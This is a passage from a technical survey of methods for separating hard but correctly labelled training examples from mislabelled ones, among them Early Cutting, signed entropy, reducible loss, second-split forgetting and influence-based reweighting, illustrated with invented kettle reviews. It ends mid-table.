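| Static centroid distance | 34.9% | 45.4% | 49.8% | 83.1% | 89.9% |

The scarcity column has the clearest evidence that keeping hard examples matters. Filtering by summed loss left about 25,600 images, and filtering by the static centroid distance left about 25,700. The summed-loss dataset had fewer wrong labels (12% instead of 17%) but had lost most of the hardest images, and training on it gave 4.6 points lower accuracy. The test set has the same number of images in every class, so discarding the scarce classes hurts accuracy.

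The new method is less dominant than Forouzesh and Thiran suggest. Summed loss was slightly better when the hardness came from variety or closeness to the boundary, and it removed many more of the wrong labels in those cases. On Animal-10N, the top three methods in the full comparison are within 0.06 points of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. The best argument for static centroid distance is that it never did badly, which matters because an engineer with real data doesn't know in advance which kind of hardness is present.

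Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to text. All images in a class had the same level of hardness, so the experiment didn't test a rare subgroup inside a common class, such as the neutral sentence pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI. Distance to the class centre also makes most sense when the members of a class resemble each other. Negative reviews may complain about price, noise or delivery, and a lone complaint in Scots could lie far from their centre. Forouzesh and Thiran expect their conclusions to apply to other applications, but they tested only images.

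### Wrong labels that a network learns early

The methods described so far treat early learning as a sign that a label is right. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, show that some wrong labels are among the first things a network learns. They define the learning time of an example as the first epoch in which the network has predicted the recorded label twice in a row.

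Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 with systematic, instance-dependent noise. Of the 50,000 images, 20,000 had a wrong label. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on all of them, sorted the mislabelled images by learning time, and split them into five groups of 4,000. They then added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images and trained a new network. All five datasets had the same noise rate, about 12%, but the network trained with the earliest-learned group, which contained the easiest examples, had the lowest test accuracy.

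One of the pictures, an aeroplane against a large expanse of sea with the label "ship", suggests why. Many correctly labelled ships also appear against the sea, so the network learns the wrong label quickly and comes to rely more on the sea to recognise ships. In a similar dataset with 20% noise, 53.8% of the mislabelled easy examples had feature vectors closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of their true class, compared with 5.4% of other mislabelled images. Many mislabelled easy examples would therefore probably also pass a filter based on distance to the class centre.

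The textual counterpart is the "never broke" review that a labelling program marks as negative. A model that has learned the program's rule might assign probabilities of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 to the wrong label over four epochs. The mean is 0.85 and the AUM is 1.9, so this mislabelled review looks easier than any of the three reviews in the first table, and keeping only what a model learns early would preserve the error.

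Yuan and colleagues use a later stage of training to check the early one, a method they call Early Cutting. They first select the examples with the shortest learning times. They then take the network from the point where it begins to overfit and remove an example from the selection if it meets three conditions:

- its loss is among the highest 10%, so the later network contradicts the label;
- the network's confidence in its own prediction is among the highest 20%;
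- the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is among the lowest 20%, which means that small changes to the picture would hardly affect the loss.

The network must therefore have learned the label early and confidently abandoned it later. (Second-split forgetting, a related method, looks for labels that a network abandons when it moves on to new data.)

One round of Early Cutting removes few images. With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, it removed 300 more images than selection by learning time alone. Of these, 91% were mislabelled, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. With two kinds of noise that do not depend on the image, only 46% and 56% of the removed images were mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues consider losing some correctly labelled images tolerable because images that a network learns early tend to be plentiful and redundant.

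The method reached 66.5% accuracy when repeated over several rounds on a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, compared with 58.6% for the next best method and 54.5% for ordinary training. This is a large gain on realistic noise, but Yuan and colleagues tested only images and leave text as an open question. They also warn that when some classes are rare, it may be difficult to tell mislabelled easy examples from correctly labelled hard ones, and the method could remove the hard ones. It also can't correct a network that keeps the wrong rule throughout training.

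### Combining uncertainty with agreement

A model can be as uncertain about a hard example as about a mislabelled one, as the two photographs of harmless moles in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* showed. To tell them apart, the paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model's probabilities are spread evenly, and gives it a sign. In each epoch, the entropy counts as positive if the top prediction matches the recorded label and negative if it doesn't. The sum of these values over all epochs is the signed entropy integral.

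A hard example that the model eventually learns has negative terms early and positive ones later, which partly cancel, while a mislabelled example has negative terms throughout. For the three reviews in the first table, the sums are 0.24 for A, −1.00 for B and −1.06 for C. The sign separates A from the other two, but the correctly labelled C now looks slightly more suspicious than the mislabelled B.

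Oddly, the measure also counts a confident prediction against the label for less than an uncertain one, because entropy is near zero when a prediction is nearly certain. If a model gave a wrong label a probability of 0.001 in all four epochs, the sum would be only −0.03. This may matter little where networks stay uncertain about mislabelled images, as they did in the paper's data, but a strong pretrained language model could well give a wrong label a probability near zero from the start.

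The paper tested the measure on medical images with deliberately wrong labels. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong labels in photographs of skin lesions, where the errors imitate the mistakes of a trained classifier.

| Measure | 10% noise | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the sign | 35.3 | 45.1 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| AUM | 43.0 | 57.2 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
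| Signed entropy | 47.8 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Signed entropy, ordinary image network | 45.7 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 76.3 |

Adding the sign raised the score by 12 to 17 points at every noise rate. Signed entropy's advantage over AUM is less certain. The third row uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and with an ordinary network the advantage disappears at 20% and 30% noise. On prostate tissue, though, signed entropy was clearly better with either network. It also did better than AUM on natural errors, scoring 83.6 to AUM's 80.3 on chest X-rays and 81.4 to 74.5 on CIFAR-100 with human mistakes.

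All methods did worst at 10% noise, where even the best score on skin lesions was below 50. If precision and recall were equal, more than half of the flagged images would be correctly labelled and more than half of the errors would be missed. The paper also leaves out ambiguous examples, because it assumes each image has a single right label.

### Giving up on contradicted labels

An engineer can change the loss instead of filtering the data, so that the model no longer fits labels it strongly contradicts. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, and its slope is −1/p. The slope's size is 1.25 at a probability of 0.8 and 20 at 0.05, so the loss is steepest for the labels most likely to be wrong.

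*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes two losses that remove this pressure. When the probability of the recorded label is very low, their slope becomes either zero, so training ignores the label, or positive, so training moves the model further away from it. The paper uses these losses inside existing detectors, including AUM. They are meant to make label errors easier to find, because a mislabelled example keeps a low margin when the model is no longer trained to fit it.

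The approach carries the same risk for hard examples as BrownBoost, the boosting method that stops fitting examples it has repeatedly misclassified. After four epochs, texts B and C both have a probability of 0.05, so a loss that stops fitting B also stops fitting C, and C will then look even more like a wrong label.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights each example using two numbers, the probability p that the model gives to the recorded label and the highest probability m that it gives to any label. If p equals m and both are high, the example counts as easy. If m is low, the model is undecided and the example counts as moderate. If p is low and m is high, the model confidently prefers another label and the example counts as hard, a category that here includes mislabelled examples. Three adjustable parameters set the weights for these regions. Training updates them after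 every batch to reduce the weighted loss on a validation set, which may itself contain wrong labels.

With three or more labels, m helps distinguish a confident contradiction from indecision. Stacey and colleagues' results on SNLI suggest the distinction is useful, since selecting uncertain pairs brought in fewer wrong labels than selecting misclassified ones. With two labels, a misclassified text always has m = 1 − p, so m adds no information. Moturu and colleagues tested their method mostly on images.

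*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) ran a small test of a robust loss on text. It relabelled suspect texts with GPT-4o, which left some errors, then trained on them with either the ordinary loss or a reversed version that caps the penalty for contradicting a label. The reversed loss was 1.1 to 2.0 points better in all 16 combinations of dataset and noise. This shows that capping the penalty helps when wrong labels remain, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect on rare, correctly labelled texts.

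### Calibration and the evidence from text

Dataset cartography was developed on text. The main test of AUM and the final loss on text is *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025), which used 19 text and tabular datasets, including film reviews, news and text messages. The static centroid distance, Early Cutting and signed entropy come from experiments on images, and it is unknown whether they work as well on text.

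Chibane and colleagues took their wrong labels from labelling rules, such as one that marks every film review containing "pleasant" as positive, so the noise was systematic. But their classifiers, which scored each text by a weighted sum over its words, were much simpler than a language model. The researchers also computed AUM from probabilities instead of logits.

A classifier trained on unbalanced data tends to give too little probability to the rarer labels, so detectors tend to flag correctly labelled examples of these classes as suspicious. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies. Suppose a classifier gives "spam" a probability of 0.3 for a group of messages, and 60% of them are spam. Calibration raises 0.3 to 0.6, and the margin for a message labelled "spam" rises from −0.4 to 0.2.

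The effect was visible in a set of text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate. Without calibration, the five messages with the lowest AUM were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct. With calibration, the lowest five included two advertisements for a free phone that the rules had labelled legitimate. Across the 19 datasets, the detectors discarded examples of rare classes at a disproportionate rate only without calibration. Calibration also significantly lowered the test loss of classifiers trained on the filtered data, for all four detectors compared.

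Calibration needs extra labelled examples, but a few dozen were enough to help, and using more than a few hundred added little. Clean labels worked best, while calibrating on labels as noisy as the training data was no worse than not calibrating. But Chibane and colleagues also used clean validation data to choose the settings and the share of examples to discard, so their results depend on more clean labels than calibration alone requires.

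The improvement is between classes and doesn't extend to rare texts within a common class. Calibration adjusts all probabilities for a label by the same curve, so if the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.05 for both the mislabelled review B and the Scots complaint C, their probabilities will still be equal after calibration.

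## Telling hard from wrong with held-out data, a second model or group structure

A mislabelled review and a dataset's only complaint in Scots can look the same throughout a training run, because in both cases no similar text supports the label. Telling them apart takes further evidence, which can come from a model trained on other data, from what the same model forgets when trained further on other data, or from features that suspect texts share.

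### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, ask which example would most reduce a model's loss on unseen data if the model trained on it next. Trying every candidate would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H a set of held-out examples, and (x, y) a candidate text with its label. If p(H | …) is the probability a model gives to the labels in H, then

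log p(H | D and (x, y)) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | x, D and H) − log p(y | x, D).

The left side should be as high as possible. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. The last term, with its minus sign, is the current model's loss on the candidate. The middle term is minus the loss of a model that has also learned from H. The best candidate is therefore the one with the highest

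reducible loss = (loss of the current model) − (loss of a model that has also trained on H).

Keeping that second model up to date would take a lot of compute, so Mindermann and colleagues train a reference model once, on the held-out data alone. At each step they compute the reducible loss for every example in a large batch and train on the 10% with the highest values.

The losses below are invented, and all four reviews carry the label "negative".

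| Review | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned: "Leaked on day one, sent it back." | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| Mislabelled: "Boils fast, pours cleanly, would buy again." | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | No |
| Hard but learnable: "This kettle lasted two whole weeks." | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Rare: the only complaint in Scots | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | No, wrongly |

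Reducible loss ranks the hard review first, whereas current loss would put the mislabelled one first. The mislabelled review's reducible loss is below zero because the held-out data don't make "negative" plausible for it either. The hard review's reducible loss of 2.4 means that the reference model gives its label about 11 times the probability that the current model does, so other data evidently contain the information needed to learn it.

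The method assumes that a correct label can be predicted from other data. The Scots complaint breaks this assumption because the held-out data contain nothing like it. The reference model therefore does almost as badly on the complaint as the current model does, and the complaint ranks barely above a review that the current model has already learned.

### How well it works on noisy data and on text

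The table compares the final accuracy of models trained on the examples with the highest loss, on random examples and on the examples with the highest reducible loss. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing-1M are image datasets. Clothing-1M's labels come from the web and include many natural errors. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and CoLA contains sentences to classify as grammatical or not.

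| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| SST-2 (text) | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| CoLA (text) | 78% | 76% | 80% |

On CIFAR-10, Mindermann and colleagues found that selecting examples by loss was slightly better than random selection, but accuracy collapsed when they added wrong labels. Selecting by reducible loss gave the same accuracy with and without the wrong labels. Selecting by lowest reference loss alone gave lower accuracy than random selection on both text datasets, probably because the model kept training on examples it had already learned.

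The text results show faster learning more clearly than resistance to noise, because neither text dataset had added errors. On SST-2, the model reached 90% accuracy in three epochs instead of six. On CoLA, it reached 75% in three epochs, compared with 34 for random selection and eight for selection by loss.

A reference model can be quite poor and still be useful. The one for Clothing-1M trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy. For the smaller image datasets, a network with 21 times fewer parameters worked as well as a full-sized one. A team without spare data can split the training set in two, train a reference model on each half, and use it to score the other half. Gao and colleagues scored preference pairs similarly, but without subtracting one loss from another.

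A weak reference model may make learnable examples look unlearnable, an effect these experiments don't measure. For example, the earlier review is a complaint only if the reader works out how long a new kettle needs for a litre. A small reference model can't do the sum, so its loss is high and the review looks unlearnable, even if the larger model in training could learn it. The shortcuts do change which examples are selected. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation with a much more exact and compute-heavy version of the method was 0.63 with a reference model that trained only on held-out data, and 0.51 when that model was also smaller.

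The method treats rare examples this way partly by design, because it is meant to reduce average loss on data like the held-out set. In one test, Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images in 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of those in the other 80. Selection by loss chose more images from the reduced classes than random selection did, while selection by reducible loss chose somewhat fewer. Mindermann and colleagues leave open how the method would affect minority groups in practice, and suggest using a held-out set in which every group is well represented. If that set included a few dozen Scots complaints, the reference loss for the Scots complaint in the table would fall, so its reducible loss would rise.

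Systematic noise can make the method favour mislabelled texts over correctly labelled ones. Suppose the program that labels every review containing "broke" as negative has also labelled the held-out data. The reference model learns the program's rule and gives a mislabelled "never broke" review a loss of perhaps 0.3. If the current model hasn't learned the rule yet and has a loss of 3.0, the reducible loss is 2.7, higher than for any review in the table. A correctly labelled "never broke" review contradicts the rule, so its reference loss is high and the method skips it. To prevent this, the held-out labels need to be checked or at least come from a different source.

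### What a network forgets when it trains on new data

Held-out data can also expose wrong labels after a network has memorised them. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) describes the following procedure.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it gets every label right, including the wrong ones.
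3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. Test it on the first half after every epoch. The forgetting time of an example is the epoch after which the network never gets its label right again.

The mislabelled review "Boils fast, pours cleanly, would buy again" should have a short forgetting time, because the second half contains plenty of similar praise labelled "positive", and training on it pushes the prediction back to "positive". The Scots complaint looked like an error in a single training run because it had no similar texts, but it should have a longer forgetting time. The second half contains nothing like it, so no example there contradicts its label, and the network forgets the label only slowly as its parameters drift. A difficult type of complaint that appears in both halves should hardly be forgotten, because the second half keeps reinforcing it.

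Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with far more parameters than examples. They assume that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples and that different groups have unrelated features. After a moderate amount of training on the second half, the model has forgotten the mislabelled examples but not the rare ones. With unlimited training it forgets both, so the engineer has to check before then to tell them apart.

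The experiments on images mostly agree. When Maini and colleagues mixed photographs with much simpler handwritten digits, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much faster. To test the effect of rarity, they grouped CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broader ones, with subclasses of 32 to 500 images. Networks took longer to learn images from small subclasses, but forgetting time had almost no correlation with subclass size. Even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, so this experiment doesn't test an example as isolated as the Scots complaint.

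They measured how well forgetting time finds wrong labels by changing 10% of the labels at random and computing the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times forgotten during first-half training | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
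| Learning time in the first half | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Share of first-half epochs with a correct prediction | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean probability of the label, first half | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Forgetting time | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Maini and colleagues contrast forgetting time's score of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 with a range of 0.58 to 0.90 for first-half measures. This range omits mean probability (the measure behind dataset cartography), which scored slightly higher than forgetting time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the share of correct epochs also scored higher than forgetting time. Forgetting time is therefore not clearly better on its own, but combining it with learning time gave the best result on all three datasets.

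An AUC of 0.94 also leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. A cutoff that catches 85% of the wrong labels might also flag 12% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 examples with 10% noise, it would flag 850 wrong labels and 1,080 correct ones. With 4% noise, as in the inspected sample of SNLI, it would flag 340 wrong labels and about 1,150 correct ones.

Another experiment gives some evidence on whether the false alarms are valuable hard examples, which the AUC doesn't show. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the images the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the images it forgot first was less harmful than random removal, and with added noise, removing them improved accuracy. Many of the images learned last were therefore useful, while those forgotten first were mostly dispensable.

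The evidence on text is a list of ten SST-2 sentences that a BERT model forgot within three epochs of training on the second half of the data. All ten have wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" with the label "positive". The setup was the same as for images, where a tenth of the labels were flipped, so these errors may have been introduced deliberately. Ten top-ranked examples can't show how many errors the ranking misses or how it treats rare sentences.

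The method fails most clearly on examples that contradict a spurious correlation. In a task with only horses and aeroplanes, the first images that the network forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. Their labels were right, but most aeroplanes in the second half appeared in the sky, so training on that half pushed the network towards labelling any picture with a sky "aeroplane". Maini and colleagues present this as a way to discover spurious correlations, and it may well be. But an engineer who deleted the first-forgotten examples as errors would remove the groups that retraining is meant to help. In MultiNLI, these would probably include neutral sentence pairs with a negation word.

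The learning rate in the second phase also matters. A large network can learn the second half without forgetting the first if the rate is very low, but it may forget everything if the rate is very high.

### Removing outliers before upweighting

The most direct test on text changes one step of Just Train Twice. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) train a first BERT model, collect its errors, and remove outliers from the error set before upweighting the rest. By their formula, the outliers stay in the training data at normal weight. A hard example misidentified as an outlier therefore loses its extra weight, but the second model still trains on it.

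An outlier here is an example whose feature vector lies far from the average vector of its recorded class. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the class varies in each direction. If the members of a class typically differ by 10 units in one feature and by 1 unit in another, a gap of 10 units is unremarkable in the first feature and extreme in the second. The static centroid distance of Forouzesh and Thiran also measures distance from the class centre, but without this adjustment. A statistical test then flags examples that would be very unlikely at such a distance if the class followed a bell-shaped distribution. (The inequality printed in the paper would instead label the typical examples as outliers, which contradicts the surrounding text and is probably a slip.)

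Chen and colleagues tested the method on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In both datasets, negation words are spuriously correlated with the label. The worst group in FEVER consists of supported claims with a negation word, such as "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage". Each result is the average of five runs.

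| Training method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 72.0% | 87.8% | 48.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.0% | 75.5% | 86.8% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 83.0% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 50.2% |

Removing outliers raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.8 points without lowering average accuracy. On FEVER it recovered part of the loss in average accuracy but didn't raise worst-group accuracy. The worst group has only about 60 claims in the test set, so a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed. Its accuracy under Just Train Twice had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, or about two claims.

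Just Train Twice helped on MultiNLI in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but not in Idrissi and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues trained the first model with plain gradient descent, which fits the earlier suggestion that the gain depends on the optimiser. However, they also used a longer list of negation words, so their groups are different.

To see what the method had flagged, they read 100 outliers and 100 inliers from each dataset. On FEVER, 24 of the outliers had wrong labels, compared with one of the inliers. One of the mislabelled claims dated a song to 1968 and was labelled "supports", although the evidence gave 1998. On MultiNLI, 10 outliers and 4 inliers had wrong labels, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no label errors in the other 76 FEVER outliers, some of which may be the rare, correctly labelled texts that deserve extra weight.

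The method removed 2,077 outliers from FEVER's error set. If a quarter of them were mislabelled, about 1,560 correctly labelled claims lost their extra weight. The mislabelled share may be higher, because the paper defines the sampled sets over all training examples, and outliers that the model also misclassified are probably mislabelled more often.

It is also uncertain whether removing errors caused the gain on MultiNLI. Nearly all the removed examples were labelled "entailment" in MultiNLI or "supports" in FEVER. The worst group in MultiNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word, lost few or no examples. Its accuracy may have risen because the second model saw fewer extra copies of entailment pairs and so shifted the boundary between the labels. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entailment pairs from the error set would test this, but Chen and colleagues compared their method only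 with ordinary training and the original Just Train Twice.

### Upweighting only what a simple rule can describe

An engineer can help a neglected group without judging texts one at a time. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes that a simple rule can describe any group worth upweighting, such as "waterbirds on land", whereas randomly mislabelled examples have nothing in common. The method therefore restricts how the weights are set. CVaR DRO, described earlier, can upweight any set of high-loss examples, but here a small second network sets the weights using only each example's recorded label and its features in the main network.

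The two networks train together. The main one minimises the weighted loss, and the second one chooses weights w between 0 and 1 to maximise

average of w × (loss − η), minus a penalty for complexity,

where η is a threshold. The word "bitrate" refers to the number of bits needed to describe the weighting rule. Singling out 200 arbitrary texts among 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 30,000 and one of two labels takes about 16.

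To see how this blocks random noise, suppose 2% of the reviews have random wrong labels and an average loss of 3.0, the others have an average loss of 0.2, and η is 1. If a simple rule is unrelated to the errors, about 2% of the reviews it selects will be mislabeled, so the selected reviews will have an average loss of about 0.26. Each one then contributes −0.74 to the sum on average, so the best weight is zero.

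| Set of reviews | Simple rule that selects it | Average loss of the selection | Contribution per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Complaints in Scots | Dialect and label "negative" | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| "Never broke" reviews that a program marked negative | One phrase and label "negative" | 3.0 | +2.0 |

The method is designed for the case in the second row, but it needs enough Scots complaints to form a group. A single complaint takes as much description as a single error, so the constraint prevents the method from giving extra weight to isolated hard examples as well as isolated wrong labels.

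The last row shows how the assumption fails when noise is systematic. The program's errors share a phrase, so a simple rule finds them, and in this example they get weight ahead of the Scots complaints. The paper acknowledges that the main network will end up memorising mislabelled examples if the weighting rule can cleanly separate them despite the constraint. If the main network has already learned the program's mistake, the correctly labelled "never broke" reviews have the high losses, and the method upweights them.

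On CivilComments without added noise, the method's worst-group accuracy was 68.7% or 68.9%, depending on the penalty, compared with 69.4% for Just Train Twice and 60.2% for CVaR DRO. The constraint therefore closes most of the gap between CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice, but it is no better than Just Train Twice's fixed error set on text without added noise. The method did significantly better than both when the researchers flipped random labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, but they didn't run that test on text. They also tuned the method on validation data with group labels.

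### Replacing a label with its neighbours' majority

Features can also help repair labels before the error set is built. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) replace each training label with the most common label among the k examples with the closest feature vectors. They then apply RAD, which resembles Just Train Twice but retrains only the network's last layer. The combined method, KNN-RAD, is one of those Jo and colleagues compare.

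The approach assumes that noise is random and that an example's neighbours mostly share its true label. If both hold, more neighbours make the vote more reliable. For example, if 30% of labels are wrong and all the neighbours truly belong to the same class, the majority label is wrong about 7.8% of the time with 11 neighbours and about 0.1% of the time with 51.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments after Stromberg and colleagues flipped a share of the labels. Group downsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, used the true groups.

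| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| RAD after label spreading | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Group downsampling | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The first row is some of the clearest evidence on how label noise in text affects retraining on errors. RAD lost only 3.5 points at 20% noise, then another 23 at 30%. Label spreading prevented nearly all of this loss. The conditions were favourable, though, because the network that supplied the features had trained on clean labels and only the data for retraining the last layer were noisy. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, KNN-RAD lost almost seven points on CivilComments at 30% noise. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Stromberg and colleagues recorded only whether a comment mentioned any minority identity.

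The contrast can be much larger on images. SELF, a related method, retrains the last layer on only the misclassified examples with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% with 10% noise, and label spreading brought it back to 89.6%.

Using more neighbours in the vote can mislabel rare examples. If a dataset contains ten complaints in Scots and k is 51, at least 41 of each complaint's neighbours are something else. If those are mostly positive reviews, the vote changes a correct "negative" to "positive". Stromberg and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a set of coloured digits, where some small clusters lay closer to the other class than to their own, and they had to use fewer neighbours there. No value of k works well for a dataset with both more noise and small groups, because the noise requires a larger k and the small groups require a smaller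 one.

The vote also misses systematic errors, because the neighbours of a mislabelled "never broke" review are likely to be other "never broke" reviews, which the program has marked negative too.

### Weighting towards a small trusted set

A set of examples with verified labels can reveal this kind of error, because its labels don't contain the program's mistake. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set to weight the rest of the data, by estimating whether training on each example would help the model with the verified ones. POTER, described earlier, instead weights examples by their similarity to trusted ones.

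1. Set aside a tenth of the training data and train a network on the rest in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and fit that layer to the tenth, with equal weights at first.
3. For every example in the tenth, estimate how a slightly higher weight would change the loss of each group in the trusted set.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would lower these losses and reduce those of the others, paying most attention to the groups with the highest loss. No weight can fall below zero.
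5. Refit the last layer with the new weights and repeat.

The estimate in the third step, called an influence function, is

influence = −(gradient of the group's loss) · Q⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss),

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The two gradients show how each loss changes as the last layer changes, and Q⁻¹ accounts for how far the refitted layer would move. A negative influence means that more weight on the example would lower the group's loss. Retraining only the last layer makes Q small enough to invert.

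Suppose the trusted set contains several "never broke" reviews correctly labelled "positive". If the program has marked another "never broke" review negative, giving that review more weight would push the model towards "negative" for the phrase and raise the loss on the trusted reviews. The method therefore lowers its weight, however many other reviews share the error, and raises the weight of a correctly labelled one. It judges each review by its effect on the trusted set, whether or not the model currently classifies that review correctly.

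On text without added noise, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, reached 77.7% and 70.0%. Retraining the last layer directly on group-labelled validation data gave 74.7% and 70.1%, so the trusted examples were more useful for weighting other data than as training data. Dropping Q from the estimate lowered the results to 74.7% and 68.9%. Like other methods in this family, it raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

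Qiao and colleagues then randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted tenth, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all mislabelled examples from the smaller groups ended up with weights near zero, while the weights of most correctly labelled examples from those groups rose. The test was easier than the noise rate suggests, because they left the labels unchanged in the other nine-tenths of the training data, from which the network learned its features. They also didn't test systematic noise, so the "never broke" example is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

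The method depends on the quality and coverage of the trusted set. The experiments used half of the usual validation data for this, with a class label and a group label for every example. The other half had to be kept separate for choosing settings, because using the same examples for both purposes led to overfitting. If the trusted set contains no complaints in Scots, the method has no basis for giving them more weight. If the labelling program also supplied the trusted labels, the method will give more weight to examples that repeat the program's mistakes.

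## When the data cannot decide: checking labels with people and language models

A trusted set can expose a labelling program's mistake because someone has checked the set's labels independently. Without such outside information, no method can always tell hard examples from wrong ones, because the same texts and labels could come from correct labelling of hard examples or from labelling errors.

### One dataset, two histories

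Suppose 40 of 10,000 kettle reviews resemble "Just what I needed, another kettle", and all 40 are labelled "negative". If the writers were sarcastic, the reviews are a rare, correctly labelled group, and a model that takes them for praise needs more training on them. But the writers may be kettle collectors who meant what they wrote, and the annotators may have misread all 40 as sarcastic. More training on these reviews would then teach the model to mistake sincere praise for complaints.

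The dataset is identical either way, so every score that an engineer can compute from it is identical too, including the loss, the margin and the forgetting time. A rule that keeps the 40 reviews when their labels are right also keeps them when their labels are wrong. Holding out part of the data doesn't help if the same annotators labelled that part. Bayes' rule expresses the same point:

odds that the labels are right, given the data = odds beforehand × P(data | labels right) / P(data | labels wrong).

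If both histories were equally likely to produce this dataset, the last fraction is 1 and the data leave the odds where they were.

An assumption about the noise can change that fraction. If errors are random and affect 2% of labels, the chance that all 40 reviews are mislabelled is 0.02⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁸, so the labels are almost certainly right. Random noise would hardly ever produce 40 matching errors, so even if most real noise is random, that matters little here. The likely explanations are a rare group of correctly labelled reviews or a systematic mistake, and how common each is depends on the annotators and their instructions. Experiments with injected noise are a poor guide here, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite evidence that injected errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

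Even with random noise, a single text can remain in doubt. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a review a 5% chance of being negative, its recorded label is "negative", and 2% of labels are flipped at random. The probability that the label is wrong is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%.

The label is probably right, although the model alone would bet 19 to 1 against it.

Outside evidence can settle such cases. The writers' own star ratings would show whether they liked their kettles. It would also help to know who labelled the reviews, since 40 labels from one annotator are more suspicious than 40 from twenty people. Checking a small sample of the labels is often enough. If half of the 40 were wrong, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be right is about 1 in 4,600. New annotators' readings of the same texts are weaker evidence, because they may misread the texts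 in the same way as the original annotators.

### What people make of misclassified film reviews

Martins, Vaz-de-Melo and Santos (2021), in *Why Do Document-Level Polarity Classifiers Fail?*, relied on the writers' ratings in this way. They collected 415,867 film reviews from the website Metacritic, which tells reviewers what each score means, and assumed that a positive or negative score reflects the reviewer's real opinion. They left out reviews with middling scores.

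Annotators then guessed each reviewer's verdict from the text alone and recorded whether they were confident. Two annotators read every review, and a third read those on which the two disagreed. The table compares a balanced sample of 800 reviews with reviews that BERT had misclassified, 77 by professional critics and 71 by ordinary users.

| What the annotators made of the text | Critics, whole sample | Critics, misclassified | Users, whole sample | Users, misclassified |
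|---|---|---|---|---|
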